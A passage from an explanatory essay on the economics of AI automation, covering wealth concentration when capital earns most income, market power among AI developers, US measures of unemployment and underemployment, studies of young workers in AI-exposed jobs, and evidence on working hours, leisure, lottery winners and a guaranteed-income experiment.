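This objection is stronger for wear than for obsolescence. A worn-out robot does no work, but a chip that has lost 30 percent of its price because a better one has appeared still does as many calculations, and an owner who reinvests gets more computing power for each dollar. Obsolescence can therefore lower investors' returns while the economy's capacity to replace workers keeps growing. It can also redistribute wealth among the rich, since an owner who has put everything into last year's technology may lose that wealth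 to a newcomer.

Albrecht's other limit is scarcity. If production needs land, energy or anything else that people cannot easily make more of, the return to machines eventually falls. Trammell and Patel agree that the owners of natural resources could end up with all income once solar panels and robot factories fill the world. They expect that to take a long time, because those owners now receive at most about 5 percent of income for their resources. Scarcity would protect the owners of land and minerals, but it would help other people only if ownership were widespread.

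In his basic model, Albrecht also assumes that people supply as much capital as the economy can use at a fixed return. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo reach a different result because they drop this assumption. Albrecht notes that rich people may become more patient as their wealth grows and accept lower returns, which would let them accumulate wealth for longer. Nobody knows how savers would behave in an economy many times richer than today's, and he admits he does not know the answer to most of these questions.

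### Why large fortunes may grow faster

Even with all income going to capital, inequality would settle at some high level if everyone saved the same proportion of their income and earned the same return. A family with ten times as much wealth as another would still have ten times as much a century later. Trammell and Patel's argument that inequality will keep growing therefore also depends on the rich saving a larger share of their income and earning higher returns.

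Suppose one family starts with $1 million, earns 8 percent a year and reinvests half of its earnings, so its fortune grows by 4 percent a year. Another starts with $10 million, earns 10 percent and reinvests four fifths, so its fortune grows by 8 percent a year. After 50 years the first family has $7.1 million and the second has $469 million, which is 66 times as much, up from 10 times at the start.

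There is evidence that rich people have saved more in the past and that larger fortunes earn higher returns. Piketty found that the largest US university endowments earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010, which he explained by their ability to hire better managers and invest in more kinds of assets. Researching an investment costs about the same whether the investor puts in $10,000 or $100 million. Young companies also do much of their growing while private, when most people cannot buy their shares.

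AI might narrow the gap in returns. Trammell and Patel concede that it could make private companies easier to value and small savings cheaper to pool, and that everyone with a given budget would get equally good investment advice. Ordinary investors already own parts of private AI companies through public ones, as Microsoft's shareholders do with OpenAI. But Trammell and Patel also give a reason why companies might stay private for longer in a very unequal world. Companies list on the stock market partly to reach more investors, and this would hardly be worth the cost if a few people had nearly all the money.

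Differences in how much risk people take also make wealth more unequal, even among people with the same income and opportunities. In a repeated bet with a 60 percent chance of doubling the stake and a 40 percent chance of losing it, someone who always bets a fifth of their wealth will typically see it grow by about 2 percent a round. Someone who bets half will typically lose about 3 percent a round, although the odds are favourable, and someone who bets everything will soon have nothing. A fifth is the stake given by the Kelly rule, a formula for maximising long-run growth. Trammell and Patel argue that if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, those who roughly follow this rule when they invest will eventually own almost everything.

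Fortunes have rarely lasted long enough for wealth to keep concentrating, because heirs spend them, divide them or give them away, and new entrepreneurs overtake old families. Trammell and Patel expect these forces to weaken. Wealthy families can already use trusts to stop their heirs from spending the money quickly, and AI may make such commitments easier to enforce. If machines do the work of entrepreneurs, people without capital can no longer become rich by founding companies. If wages also become a negligible part of income, young people could no longer build wealth by saving for retirement, as they do today, and a family that spent its fortune could never earn it back.

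Much of this is speculation about laws and families several generations ahead. The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends on differences in saving and returns persisting for a very long time, and those differences could change in a fully automated economy.

### Competition among AI companies

AI could also concentrate wealth much sooner if a few companies control it. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, 2025) argues that AI has characteristics that have led to concentrated markets before. Barr summarized the paper in July, saying that better models, more data and more computing power reinforce one another, which gives large companies an advantage. Barr added that companies can use AI to develop better AI, so a company that is ahead may be able to extend its lead.

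A large AI company can spread the cost of training a model over more customers. If training costs $10 billion, a company with 500 million customers spends $20 per customer, and one with 50 million spends $200. The smaller company must charge more, accept losses or train a worse model. Customers prefer the better and cheaper model, so the larger company grows further.

The effect on wealth depends on prices. Suppose an AI service is worth $100 a month to a customer and costs $10 to provide. A company without rivals could charge $90 and make $80. If several companies offer equally good services, they have reason to undercut each other until the price is close to $10, and the customer keeps about $90 of the value. Developers would still have to recover training costs, so the price could not stay at $10 for long unless they trained less or found another source of income.

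In November Barr said that competition had so far kept access to AI relatively broad, the news agency IANS (2026) reported. He warned that if a few developers came to dominate, small businesses would struggle to get comparable technology. Concentration could then spread to other industries, as the companies with the best AI took customers from the rest. The superstar companies that Autor and his colleagues studied grew in a similar way, lowering the labour share.

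The advantage from using AI to develop AI depends on how quickly others catch up. If a leader's models improve by 10 percent a month and a rival matches each model six months later, the leader stays about 77 percent ahead. For many uses, a six-month-old model is good enough, so the leader cannot charge much more for a newer one. The lead becomes decisive if rivals can no longer copy the leader's methods or afford the computing power, or if each improvement speeds up the next for the leader alone.

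Competition also determines only part of how wealth is distributed. Many AI customers are companies, and those that face little competition themselves can keep the savings as profit instead of lowering their prices. Barr similarly said in July that competition alone would not reduce inequality. Trammell and Patel's argument does not depend on monopoly. In a fully competitive economy where machines do all the work, goods would be cheap relative to the owners' incomes, but a person without capital would still have almost no money to buy them.

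## Unemployment, underemployment and leaving the labour force

People without much capital have to earn a living, so automation's effect on them depends largely on whether they can still find work. When work is scarce, people may be unemployed and looking for a job, work too few hours, work below their skill level, or give up looking. The unemployment rate counts only the first group as unemployed, so it can stay low while the other three grow.

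### How the United States measures scarce work

Most of the US figures come from a monthly survey of about 60,000 households, whose definitions appear in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). The bureau counts people as unemployed if they did no work in the survey week, were available for work, and had made a specific effort to find a job in the past four weeks. People who expect to return from a layoff also count as unemployed, even if they are not looking. Anyone who did even an hour of paid work counts as employed. The unemployment rate is the number of unemployed people divided by the labour force, which is everyone employed or unemployed. In November 2026 it was 4.0 percent, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026).

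People with too few hours appear in the statistics as "part time for economic reasons". They want full-time work and are available for it, but their employer has cut their hours or they could find only a part-time job. There were 4.8 million of them in October. The number fell by 8 percent in November, according to Marketplace's *The number of part-time workers who want full-time jobs fell in November* (2026), to about 4.5 million, or 2.7 percent of all workers. About 23 million people work part time for other reasons, such as study or childcare.

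The bureau has no monthly measure of how many people work in jobs below their skill level. The usual substitute is the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's estimate of the share of graduates in jobs that do not normally require a bachelor's degree. For graduates aged 22 to 27, the share was about 42 percent in late 2025. It has been around 40 percent for most of the period since 1990, so AI cannot explain the level. The measure is crude because it treats a degree as a skill and ignores the skills of everyone without one.

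People who have given up looking for work are outside the labour force. The bureau calls them marginally attached if they want a job, are available, and have looked in the past year but not in the past four weeks. Discouraged workers are marginally attached people who stopped looking because they believed there was no job for them. Both groups are narrow. In October, 1.6 million people were marginally attached, including 448,000 discouraged workers, while 6.0 million people outside the labour force said they wanted a job. The labour force participation rate, the share of people aged 16 and over who are working or looking for work, is a much broader indicator. It was 61.8 percent in November. The rate also falls when people retire by choice or stay longer in education.

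The bureau combines three of the four kinds of scarcity in a figure called U-6:

U-6 = (unemployed + marginally attached + part time for economic reasons) ÷ (labour force + marginally attached)

In October, U-6 was 7.9 percent. It counted 7.07 million unemployed people, 1.64 million marginally attached to the labour force and 4.84 million working part-time for economic reasons, as a share of the 170.68 million people in the labour force plus the marginally attached. Adding everyone else who wanted a job would have raised it to about 10 percent. U-6 gives a cashier who wants ten more hours the same weight as a person with no job, and it leaves out overqualified workers.

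| Measure | November 2025 | Latest figure in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 4.6% | 4.0% (November) |
| Part time for economic reasons | 5.5 million | about 4.5 million (November) |
| Marginally attached | 1.8 million | 1.6 million (October) |
| Discouraged workers | 651,000 | 448,000 (October) |
| U-6 | 8.7% | 7.9% (October) |

The rates for 2025 come from the data company Haver Analytics, and the numbers of people come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Every measure in the table improved over the year.

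### A delivery driver, an early retiree and a country of servants

A computer science graduate who cannot find a programming job delivers meals through an app. If she works 40 hours a week, she is a full-time worker and adds to neither the unemployment rate nor U-6. If she works 20 hours and wants 40, she adds to U-6, but because of her hours, not her degree. She is underemployed either way, because she wants and could do work that requires more skill. If she had left an office job to do this, employment would have fallen in the bureau's survey of employers, which omits the self-employed, but not in its household survey, which includes them.

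Her underemployment is harder to fix if AI now writes the programs she trained to write. A graduate whose skill is in demand in another city can move there, so a better match between people and jobs would end her underemployment. If no employer anywhere will pay for the skill, she has lost part of the value of her education, and searching for another job won't restore it. Both graduates count as underemployed in the New York Fed's measure. So does a graduate who chooses to deliver meals because the flexible hours let him write a novel.

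An accountant who loses his job at 59 is unemployed while he applies for other jobs. When he stops, he counts as marginally attached for up to a year after his last application, provided he tells the survey interviewer that he wants a job and could start one. After that, he is counted with retirees, students and everyone else outside the labour force. The unemployment rate falls when unemployed people stop looking for work. In a town with 95 people working and 5 unemployed, the rate is 5 percent, but if two of the five stop looking, it drops to 3 out of 98, or 3.1 percent.

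The accountant now has leisure if he chose to stop working and can afford to. One test is whether he would take his old job back at his old salary. If he would, he is short of work, even if he has a comfortable pension and calls himself retired. No official statistic records his answer, and it might change once he is used to not working.

In Meade's economy of servants to the rich, everyone has a job. Unemployment and involuntary part-time work could both be close to zero, and participation might be higher than today because nobody could afford to stay at home. The first generation would include many former engineers working as butlers, who would count as overqualified. Their children would not study engineering, so measured overqualification would eventually be low too.

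Well-paid work would be scarce in such a country, even if work in general was not, and the scarcity would show up in wages and the labour share. A broader measure of unemployment could also pick it up. The Ludwig Institute, a research organisation, counts people as "functionally unemployed" if they have no job, too few hours or very low earnings. *Nearly One in Four in U.S. Labor Force Is Functionally Unemployed* (The Intellectualist, 2026) reports that the institute put the figure at 23.5 percent of the US labour force. The name is misleading, since a cleaner who works full time for low pay is not unemployed in the ordinary sense, and a higher minimum wage would help her more than another job offer. Actual servants are still rare. Private households directly employed 614,000 people in October, about 0.4 percent of all workers, though rich people buy many more personal services through companies.

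### Young workers in American payroll records

The best-known evidence that AI is already making work scarcer comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They used records from the payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, measured mainly by the AI model GPT-4's ratings of how much a language model could speed up each task in an occupation.

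Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI, out of five, and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest, compared with a shortfall of 15 percent in July 2025. The economists found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

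The 19 percent shortfall compares young people's employment in exposed jobs with their employment in other jobs, so it does not mean that 19 percent of them are out of work. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs. If 10 move from the first group to the second, there are 90 and 110, a shortfall of 18 percent, though all 200 still have jobs. Some young workers seem to have made this move. Exposed occupations employed about 57 percent of young workers in November 2022, so their decline lowered total youth employment by about 6 percentage points. Growth in other occupations added back about 4, and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9 percent. But employment grew in every older age group, by as much as 11 percent among people aged 35 to 40, so young workers did lose ground.

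The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. Since 2022, people of all ages have left jobs less often, and among the young this decline was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found no matching change in base pay.

Their strongest evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Anthropic publishes data on which tasks people use its model Claude for, and whether they use it to automate the work or to assist them with it. Young people's employment fell in occupations where automation was most common, by about 10 percentage points for each standard deviation of automated use. The link weakened steadily with age. In occupations where people mostly used the model to assist them, employment was flat or rising, and workers over 40 gained slightly. A general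 slump in hiring would not obviously produce this pattern.

The economists call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. ADP's customers in the sample are larger than average, and exposed occupations are overrepresented among their workers. The sample includes only firms that stayed in it throughout, which may be healthier than others. The gap is smaller in national surveys. The sample covers only full-time employees, so the economists cannot tell whether the young people firms did not hire became unemployed, went back to university or started delivering food.

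### Smaller effects in other studies

In Denmark, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, such as accountants, teachers and software developers, in late 2023 and 2024. The economists linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours and compared chatbot users with non-users, before and after chatbots arrived. They found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any occupation and could rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. Users saved about 3 percent of their working time, or roughly an hour in a 37-hour week. The result is good evidence about the chatbots of 2024, but it is weak evidence about the AI of 2026 because the surveys predate AI agents that can complete long tasks on their own.

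*Labor market impacts of AI*, published in March 2026 by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic, compared workers who were exposed to AI with those who were not, using the US household survey. It measured exposure by both what AI could do and what people already use it for at work. According to a summary by Digital Applied (2026), the difference in unemployment between the two groups was small and not statistically significant. However, workers aged 22 to 25 had become about 14 percent less likely to find jobs in exposed occupations, a result that was only marginally significant. Anthropic sells the technology the study examines, but the finding about young workers is not one a company would be likely to promote.

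France shows a similar pattern. The central bank, Banque de France, found in *Generative AI* (October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. A policy brief from the Stanford institute SIEPR mentions further studies that found less hiring of young workers in exposed occupations in the United States and Britain.

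In November 2026, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Young Canadians were finding fewer jobs even in occupations with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else was making employers cautious.

### Why the results differ

The studies measure different things, so they disagree less than their headlines suggest. A firm can shrink its junior staff without dismissing anyone. If it has 100 junior employees and 30% leave each year, it must hire 30 a year to stay the same size. If it starts hiring only 24 a year, it has 94 juniors after one year, about 90 after two, and eventually 80. Hiring drops by a fifth at once, but headcount takes years to fall as far. The French finding that hiring fell while headcount stayed stable is therefore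 compatible with the American one, especially in a country where dismissing permanent staff is difficult.

Unemployment figures by occupation also miss much of this. Statisticians classify unemployed people by their last occupation, which leaves out graduates who have never had a job. In October, 778,000 Americans, about one in nine of the unemployed, were looking for their first job. If AI mainly prevents people from entering an occupation, unemployment among accountants or programmers could stay low while fewer and fewer young people join them. Existing staff may be affected too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2026 study of California with suggestive evidence that exposed workers with college degrees were losing their jobs more often.

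The results also depend on the comparison group. If AI halved the demand for human translators, those who use it and those who refuse to might both lose half their income, so comparing them would show no effect. The Danish method can therefore miss harm that spreads through a whole occupation. Comparing exposed occupations with others, as the Stanford economists did, avoids that problem but can show an effect that AI didn't cause, because exposed occupations differ from the rest in many other ways.

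Measures of exposure differ too. Ratings of what AI could do count an occupation as exposed even if hardly anyone in it uses AI. Data on how people use Claude avoid this problem, but Claude's users are not typical of all workers, and their habits change with each new model. The Stanford economists found broadly similar results for young workers with several measures, so the choice of measure probably does not explain their main finding. It matters more for the distinction between automation and augmentation, where newer data showed the benefits less clearly.

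Interest rates are the most common alternative explanation for the decline in young people's employment. Central banks raised them sharply in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and software companies that had hired freely when money was cheap stopped doing so. Fortune reported that economists at Google gave this explanation soon after the first version of the Stanford study came out. The newer version tests it by comparing occupations with similar sensitivity to interest rates, and tests other explanations in the same way. The table gives the estimated difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, for workers aged 22 to 25.

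| Other differences taken into account | Estimated gap (percentage points) | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with college degrees | −9.1 | −20 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Controlling for interest rates hardly changes the estimate, and the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. Education is a more serious problem, because controlling for it halves the gap, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. Demand for graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI is best at the kind of written knowledge that universities teach, so AI may itself have weakened that demand. In that case, controlling for education removes part of the effect the economists want to measure.

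A general hiring freeze could also hurt young people in exposed jobs most, because these jobs often require a degree and so people enter them at 22 or later. But the economists found a similar divergence in jobs that need no degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds. However, the exposed and unexposed occupations had already moved apart during the pandemic, so at least some of their differences predate ChatGPT. AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some American occupations, but we still don't know by how much, and 19 percent is more likely to be too high than too low.

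### What mass underemployment would look like

If AI were causing mass underemployment, output would keep growing while people ran short of work, whereas in an ordinary recession output falls along with employment. U-6 would probably rise faster than the unemployment rate, as employers cut hours and people gave up looking. More graduates would take jobs that do not need a degree. Experienced workers in exposed occupations would do worse than those in other occupations, and real pay would stagnate or fall even when the economy was growing.

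At the end of 2026, the US economy is growing with little hiring. Xinhua reported that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November and that job growth averaged 47,000 a month over three months. The economist Justin Wolfers found that since 2000 unemployment had fallen only once before during a quarter of such weak job growth (*Hiring Has Stalled. Why Is Unemployment Falling?*, 2026). He suggests that a shrinking population may explain this. With almost no net immigration, the country needs far fewer new jobs. Baker estimates that the likely underlying trend is 30,000 to 60,000 new jobs a month (*Six Takeaways from the November Jobs Report*, 2026).

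Low immigration could therefore hide weak demand for workers, though probably not very weak demand. The economist Guy Berger calculates in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (2026) that the labour force grew by 337,000 in the past year, compared with more than a million the year before. If another 700,000 people had joined it and none had found work, the unemployment rate would be about 4.4 percent, still slightly lower than a year earlier. Many of them would have found jobs, and their spending would have created others.

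Some reports described the labour force as shrinking, which would suggest that people were giving up looking for work. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that it lost a million people over the year. Berger attributes this to a flaw in the published series. Each January the bureau adopts new population estimates without revising the older figures, so a downward correction looks like a sudden loss of workers. The increase of 337,000 comes from an experimental series that removes this break.

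Twenty-eight percent of unemployed people had been looking for work for at least 27 weeks, the highest share since December 2021. This is also less worrying than it looks, because the share can rise when people who have been looking for a short time find jobs. If four of ten unemployed people have been looking for a long time and two of the other six find jobs, the long-term share rises from 40 to 50 percent although nobody is worse off. Berger found that almost all of the past year's fall in unemployment had been among people out of work for 14 weeks or less. The number of people looking for longer had not fallen, so the recovery had done little for them.

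Rainey reported that average hourly earnings rose by 3 percent over the year to November while prices rose by 3.7 percent, so an hour of work bought slightly less than it had a year earlier. But the broader measure of compensation, which includes benefits and bonuses, was still ahead of inflation in the third quarter. One poor year for real earnings is not enough to identify a long-term trend.

The clearest signs of mass underemployment are absent. Involuntary part-time work fell by 19 percent in a year, and 80.7 percent of people aged 25 to 54 had a job in November, close to the record of 81.9 percent in 2000. Unemployment in October was 2.1 percent in management and professional occupations, many of which are highly exposed to AI, compared with 5.5 percent in service occupations. In the ADP data, employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in exposed occupations had grown by about 10 percent since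 late 2022. Baker sees only limited evidence that AI has affected the labour market. Campbell (2026) reports in *Barr* that Barr still saw no material effect in September but urged governments and businesses to prepare.

The increase in hours may be partly connected with weak hiring. Laura Ullrich, an economist at the job site Indeed, told Marketplace that employers were giving existing staff more hours because this was faster and cheaper than recruiting new people. That helps a shop assistant who wants to work 40 hours instead of 25, but not a graduate looking for a first job. Unemployment among 20- to 24-year-olds was 7.5 percent in October, compared with 3.4 percent for people aged 25 and over.

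The young people who missed out on a first job in 2023 are now in their late twenties. The damage should stay confined to the youngest workers if this group has since caught up, but spread to older age groups as they age if they never gained the experience employers want. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' main comparison, 26- to 30-year-olds in the second most exposed fifth of occupations were already about 6 percentage points behind those in the least exposed fifth. The gap for the most exposed fifth was about 5 points, which could be due to chance, and there was no sign of a gap among workers over 35.

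## Shared leisure and why working hours have not fallen further

Free time has to be both chosen and affordable to count as leisure. Young people who cannot find a first job have plenty of free time, but few would call it leisure. A laid-off engineer with generous benefits can afford the time off but did not choose it. Someone who chooses to retire early may have too small a pension to afford it.

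The economist Alex Tabarrok argues that 40 percent unemployment and a three-day week are the same thing, according to Fortune's *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says* (2026). They are the same in total working time. If 60 of the 100 villagers work five days a week and 40 have no job, the villagers work a total of 300 days a week, the same as if all 100 work three days. But with 40 percent unemployment, the free time goes to 40 people who may not want it and who earn nothing.

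### Marienthal and early retirement

The textile factory in Marienthal, a village near Vienna, shut down around 1930, and soon about three quarters of the village's 478 families were living on unemployment relief. *Die Arbeitslosen von Marienthal* (Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, 1933) reports that villagers borrowed only about half as many library books in 1931 as in 1929, even though they had far more time to read and the library had stopped charging for loans. They also became less active in politics. When the researchers asked men to write down how they had spent each day, many could remember little besides getting up, eating and going to bed. Women's days were still full, because they had to run households on much less money.

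The Marienthal study shows how badly people can fare with free time they did not choose, but relief payments were low and ran out for many families. The study therefore cannot show how much of the apathy came from poverty and how much from having no work.

In *Retirement and Subjective Well-Being*, Eric Bonsang and Tobias Klein (2012) used a long-running German survey to compare people who retired by choice with people who had to. Those who chose to retire became less satisfied with their income and more satisfied with their free time, and their overall satisfaction with life hardly changed. Those who had to retire became less satisfied with life. In *Changing Identity*, Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) found that long-term unemployed Germans became happier when they officially retired. They attribute this to a change of status, since nobody expects a retired person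 to have a job. If they are right, being out of work would hurt less in a society where few people worked.

### Keynes's forecast and its record

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, Keynes worried that even people who could afford leisure would struggle to use it well. He based this on the rich of his own day, who had independent incomes "but no associations or duties or ties". He thought most of them had failed to find a good way to live, but he expected later generations to do better with practice. The fifteen-hour week was partly meant to ease this problem by sharing out the little work that remained.

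Keynes's 1930 forecast covered a hundred years, of which four remain. His prediction about income has come true. The Maddison Project estimates that average income is about four and a half times its 1930 level in Britain and roughly six times in the United States, within his range of four to eight.

Hours have fallen much less than Keynes expected. *The Times They Are Not Changin'* (Huberman and Minns, 2007) puts the working year in both the United States and Britain at roughly 2,300 hours in 1929. Recent OECD figures are about 1,800 hours per worker in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. The fifteen-hour week Keynes predicted would be 780 hours a year, so American hours have fallen about a third of the way to that level and British hours about half. British hours have fallen by an average of about eight a year since 1929, and at that pace they would take roughly another 85 years to reach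 780.

These figures understate how much free time has grown over a lifetime, because people now start work later and live longer after they stop. Working 2,300 hours a year from age 15 to 65 adds up to 115,000 hours. Working 1,500 hours a year from 22 to 65 adds up to 64,500, which is 44 percent less, although the working year is only 35 percent shorter. But many more women now do paid work, so paid hours per adult have fallen less than hours per worker.

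### Income and substitution effects

Higher pay affects working hours in two opposite ways. Richer people can afford more free time, which economists call the income effect. But an hour off also costs more in lost pay, and this substitution effect encourages people to work longer.

Suppose a woman has 80 hours a week to divide between paid work and free time. She values each free hour at her wage, and she always splits the total value of her time and any other income equally between free time and goods. At $20 an hour, her 80 hours are worth $1,600, so she takes $800 worth of free time, or 40 hours, and works the other 40. If her wage doubles to $40, her 80 hours are worth $3,200 and she takes $1,600 worth of free time. That is still 40 hours, so she works as long as before.

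The two effects have cancelled out. To see them separately, suppose she has to pay a fee of $800 a week after her raise, so she can just afford her old life. She now has $2,400 to divide and takes $1,200 worth of free time, or 30 hours. The substitution effect has added 10 hours of work. Without the fee, the income effect removes those 10 hours.

A dividend, such as a share of what machines earn, has only an income effect. The table shows the same woman's choices at different levels of pay, with and without a dividend.

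| Hourly pay | Weekly dividend | Hours worked | Weekly spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $0 | 40 | $800 |
| $40 | $0 | 40 | $1,600 |
| $20 | $800 | 20 | $1,200 |
| $10 | $0 | 40 | $400 |
| $10 | $800 | 0 | $800 |

In the last two rows, automation has halved her wage. Without a dividend, she works her original hours for half the money, much like the servants in Meade's bad outcome. With a dividend of $800, she stops working and spends as much as she did at the start.

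In practice, the income effect seems to have been slightly stronger than the substitution effect over the long run. Timo Boppart and Per Krusell found in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future* (2020) that working hours in rich countries have fallen by a little less than half a percent a year for more than a century.

In a chapter of Pecchi and Piga's *Revisiting Keynes*, Gary Becker and Luis Rayo use the distinction to explain Keynes's mistake. The English gentlemen whom Keynes knew lived on property, so their wealth gave them no reason to work longer. Most people since then have grown richer through higher wages, so they give up more pay for each hour they take off. By the same reasoning, Keynes could still turn out to be right if most income came from capital, wages stagnated or fell, and ordinary people owned enough of the capital to live as the gentlemen did.

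### New wants, status and unequal pay

People have also found more things to buy. If British workers cut their hours to Keynes's fifteen a week and produced as much per hour as now, average income would fall by about half, to 2.3 times its 1930 level, roughly what it was in the 1970s. Most people could live on that, but they would have to give up many goods and services that hardly existed when Keynes wrote, such as foreign holidays and modern medicine.

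Keynes distinguished absolute needs, such as food and warmth, which people can satisfy whatever others have, from relative needs, which they satisfy only by having more than others. He thought only relative needs were insatiable, since general growth can never satisfy them for everyone. Suppose 100 families want the 50 houses nearest a good school. If every family works five more hours a week to outbid the rest, prices rise and 50 families still miss out. All of them would have been better off if none had worked the extra hours, but a family that cut its hours alone would lose its chance of a house.

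Robert Frank, another contributor to the same volume, argues that Keynes drew the line between the two kinds of need in the wrong place. What counts as a decent house or a suitable coat for a job interview depends on what other people have, so even ordinary needs grow with average income. Peter Kuhn, Peter Kooreman and colleagues found some direct evidence that people react to their neighbours' spending. In *The Effects of Lottery Prizes on Winners and Their Neighbors* (2011), they studied a Dutch lottery that awards prizes, including a BMW, to ticket holders in a randomly drawn postcode. Winners' next-door neighbours also spent more on cars. The study did not test whether they worked longer to pay for them.

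Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, argues that working hours have not fallen further mainly because of how income growth was distributed. Keynes was right about output per hour, but the typical American family's income has grown much more slowly than average income, leaving the family little extra income to exchange for free time.

Slow income growth explains some of why average hours have not fallen further as average income rose, but it does not fit the pattern across workers very well. If it were the main obstacle, people whose pay rose fastest should have cut their hours most. But Mark Aguiar and Erik Hurst (2007) found in *Measuring Trends in Leisure* that the least educated Americans gained the most leisure between 1965 and 2003. Some of that extra time may have been involuntary, since less educated men in particular became less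 likely to have a job.

Inequality may also lengthen hours by raising the reward for getting ahead. Linda Bell and Richard Freeman's *The Incentive for Working Hard* (2001) compared the United States and Germany and found that people worked longer hours where pay within an occupation was more unequal. Staying late to impress a manager makes more sense if a promotion is worth an extra $50,000 a year than if it is worth $5,000. This would explain why well-paid people work long hours even though they could afford not to.

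### Why Europeans work less than Americans

In the early 1970s, Americans, French people and Germans worked about the same number of hours. Today workers average about 1,800 hours a year in the United States, 1,500 in France and 1,340 in Germany. The German figure is low partly because many women work part time. All three countries are rich and have access to the same technology, so neither income nor technology can explain most of the gap.

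Edward Prescott (2004), in *Why Do Americans Work So Much More Than Europeans?*, attributes the gap in working hours almost entirely to taxes. By his estimate, taxes took about 40 percent of an extra dollar of pay in the United States in the mid-1990s and about 60 percent in France and Germany. An hour that cost an employer $40 therefore earned an American $24 and a German $16, so the German gave up less pay by taking an hour off. Normally, lower take-home pay would also make the German poorer, which would encourage more work. But Prescott assumed that governments return the money to households as benefits and services, which leaves only the substitution effect, in which people work less because an extra hour earns them less.

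His explanation requires people to work much less when their take-home pay falls. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues estimated from Swedish lottery winners that a 1 percent cut in take-home pay, with other income making up the loss, reduces labour supply by only about 0.1 percent. At that rate, the tax difference would make Germans work about 4 percent less than Americans, but they actually work about 26 percent less.

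Individuals may respond weakly because they can rarely choose their hours on their own. Alberto Alesina, Edward Glaeser and Bruce Sacerdote (2005), in *Work and Leisure in the United States and Europe*, argue that European unions and governments reduced hours for everyone at once. European Union law guarantees four weeks of paid holiday a year, while US federal law guarantees none. Free time is also worth more when friends and family are off, so when some people work less, others want to as well.

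A general limit on hours could also stop a bidding contest like the one among the 100 families. But it takes some choice away from people who would rather work longer and earn more, so not all of the extra free time in Europe is freely chosen leisure.

### What people do when money arrives without work

Lotteries are a good test of the income effect because a prize makes people richer without changing their wage. Cesarini and his colleagues used official earnings records to study about 200,000 Swedish players aged 21 to 64. They compared people who had the same chance of winning but won different amounts. A prize of one million kronor, about $140,000, lowered a winner's annual earnings by 5.5 percent and shortened the working week by 1.3 hours. The effect began almost immediately and lasted more than ten years. About 2 in 100 winners of such a prize stopped working, and winners did not tend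 to change employer or occupation.

Americans cut their earnings more than Swedes do after winning a lottery. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2023) compared the tax records of 90,731 people who won at least $30,000 between 1999 and 2016 with those of people who won later. For every $100 of prize money, winners earned about $2.30 less a year, compared with about $1.10 in Sweden. When the prize is treated as income spread over the rest of the winner's life, each extra dollar a year reduced household earnings by about 50 cents, raised spending by 60 cents and reduced the tax on earnings by 10 cents.

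Higher-income households used more of their winnings to work less. Those in the top quarter cut their annual earnings by $3.10 per $100 won, compared with $1.30 in the bottom quarter. But low-income winners were more likely to stop working completely.

OpenAI, which Sam Altman co-founded, helped fund the largest American experiment with regular payments. It provided $24 million of the nearly $40 million in payments through the research organisation OpenResearch, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. Altman has often said that people may need some form of basic income as AI replaces jobs.

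*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) reports the results of the experiment, which ran in Texas and Illinois from November 2020 to October 2023. It randomly assigned 1,000 people to receive $1,000 a month and 2,000 to receive $50. Participants were aged 21 to 40 and had household incomes averaging about $29,900 at the start, so the larger payment raised income by about 40 percent.

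People who received $1,000 earned about $1,800 less a year than the $50 group, not counting the payments. They also worked 1.3 fewer hours a week and were 4.1 percentage points less likely to have a job. Their partners cut their hours by about as much, so household earnings fell by roughly 28 cents for each dollar received. Most of the reduction came from people who left work or stayed out of it longer. Many low-paid jobs offer little choice of hours, and 44 percent of participants with jobs had said at the start that they would prefer to work more or fewer hours.

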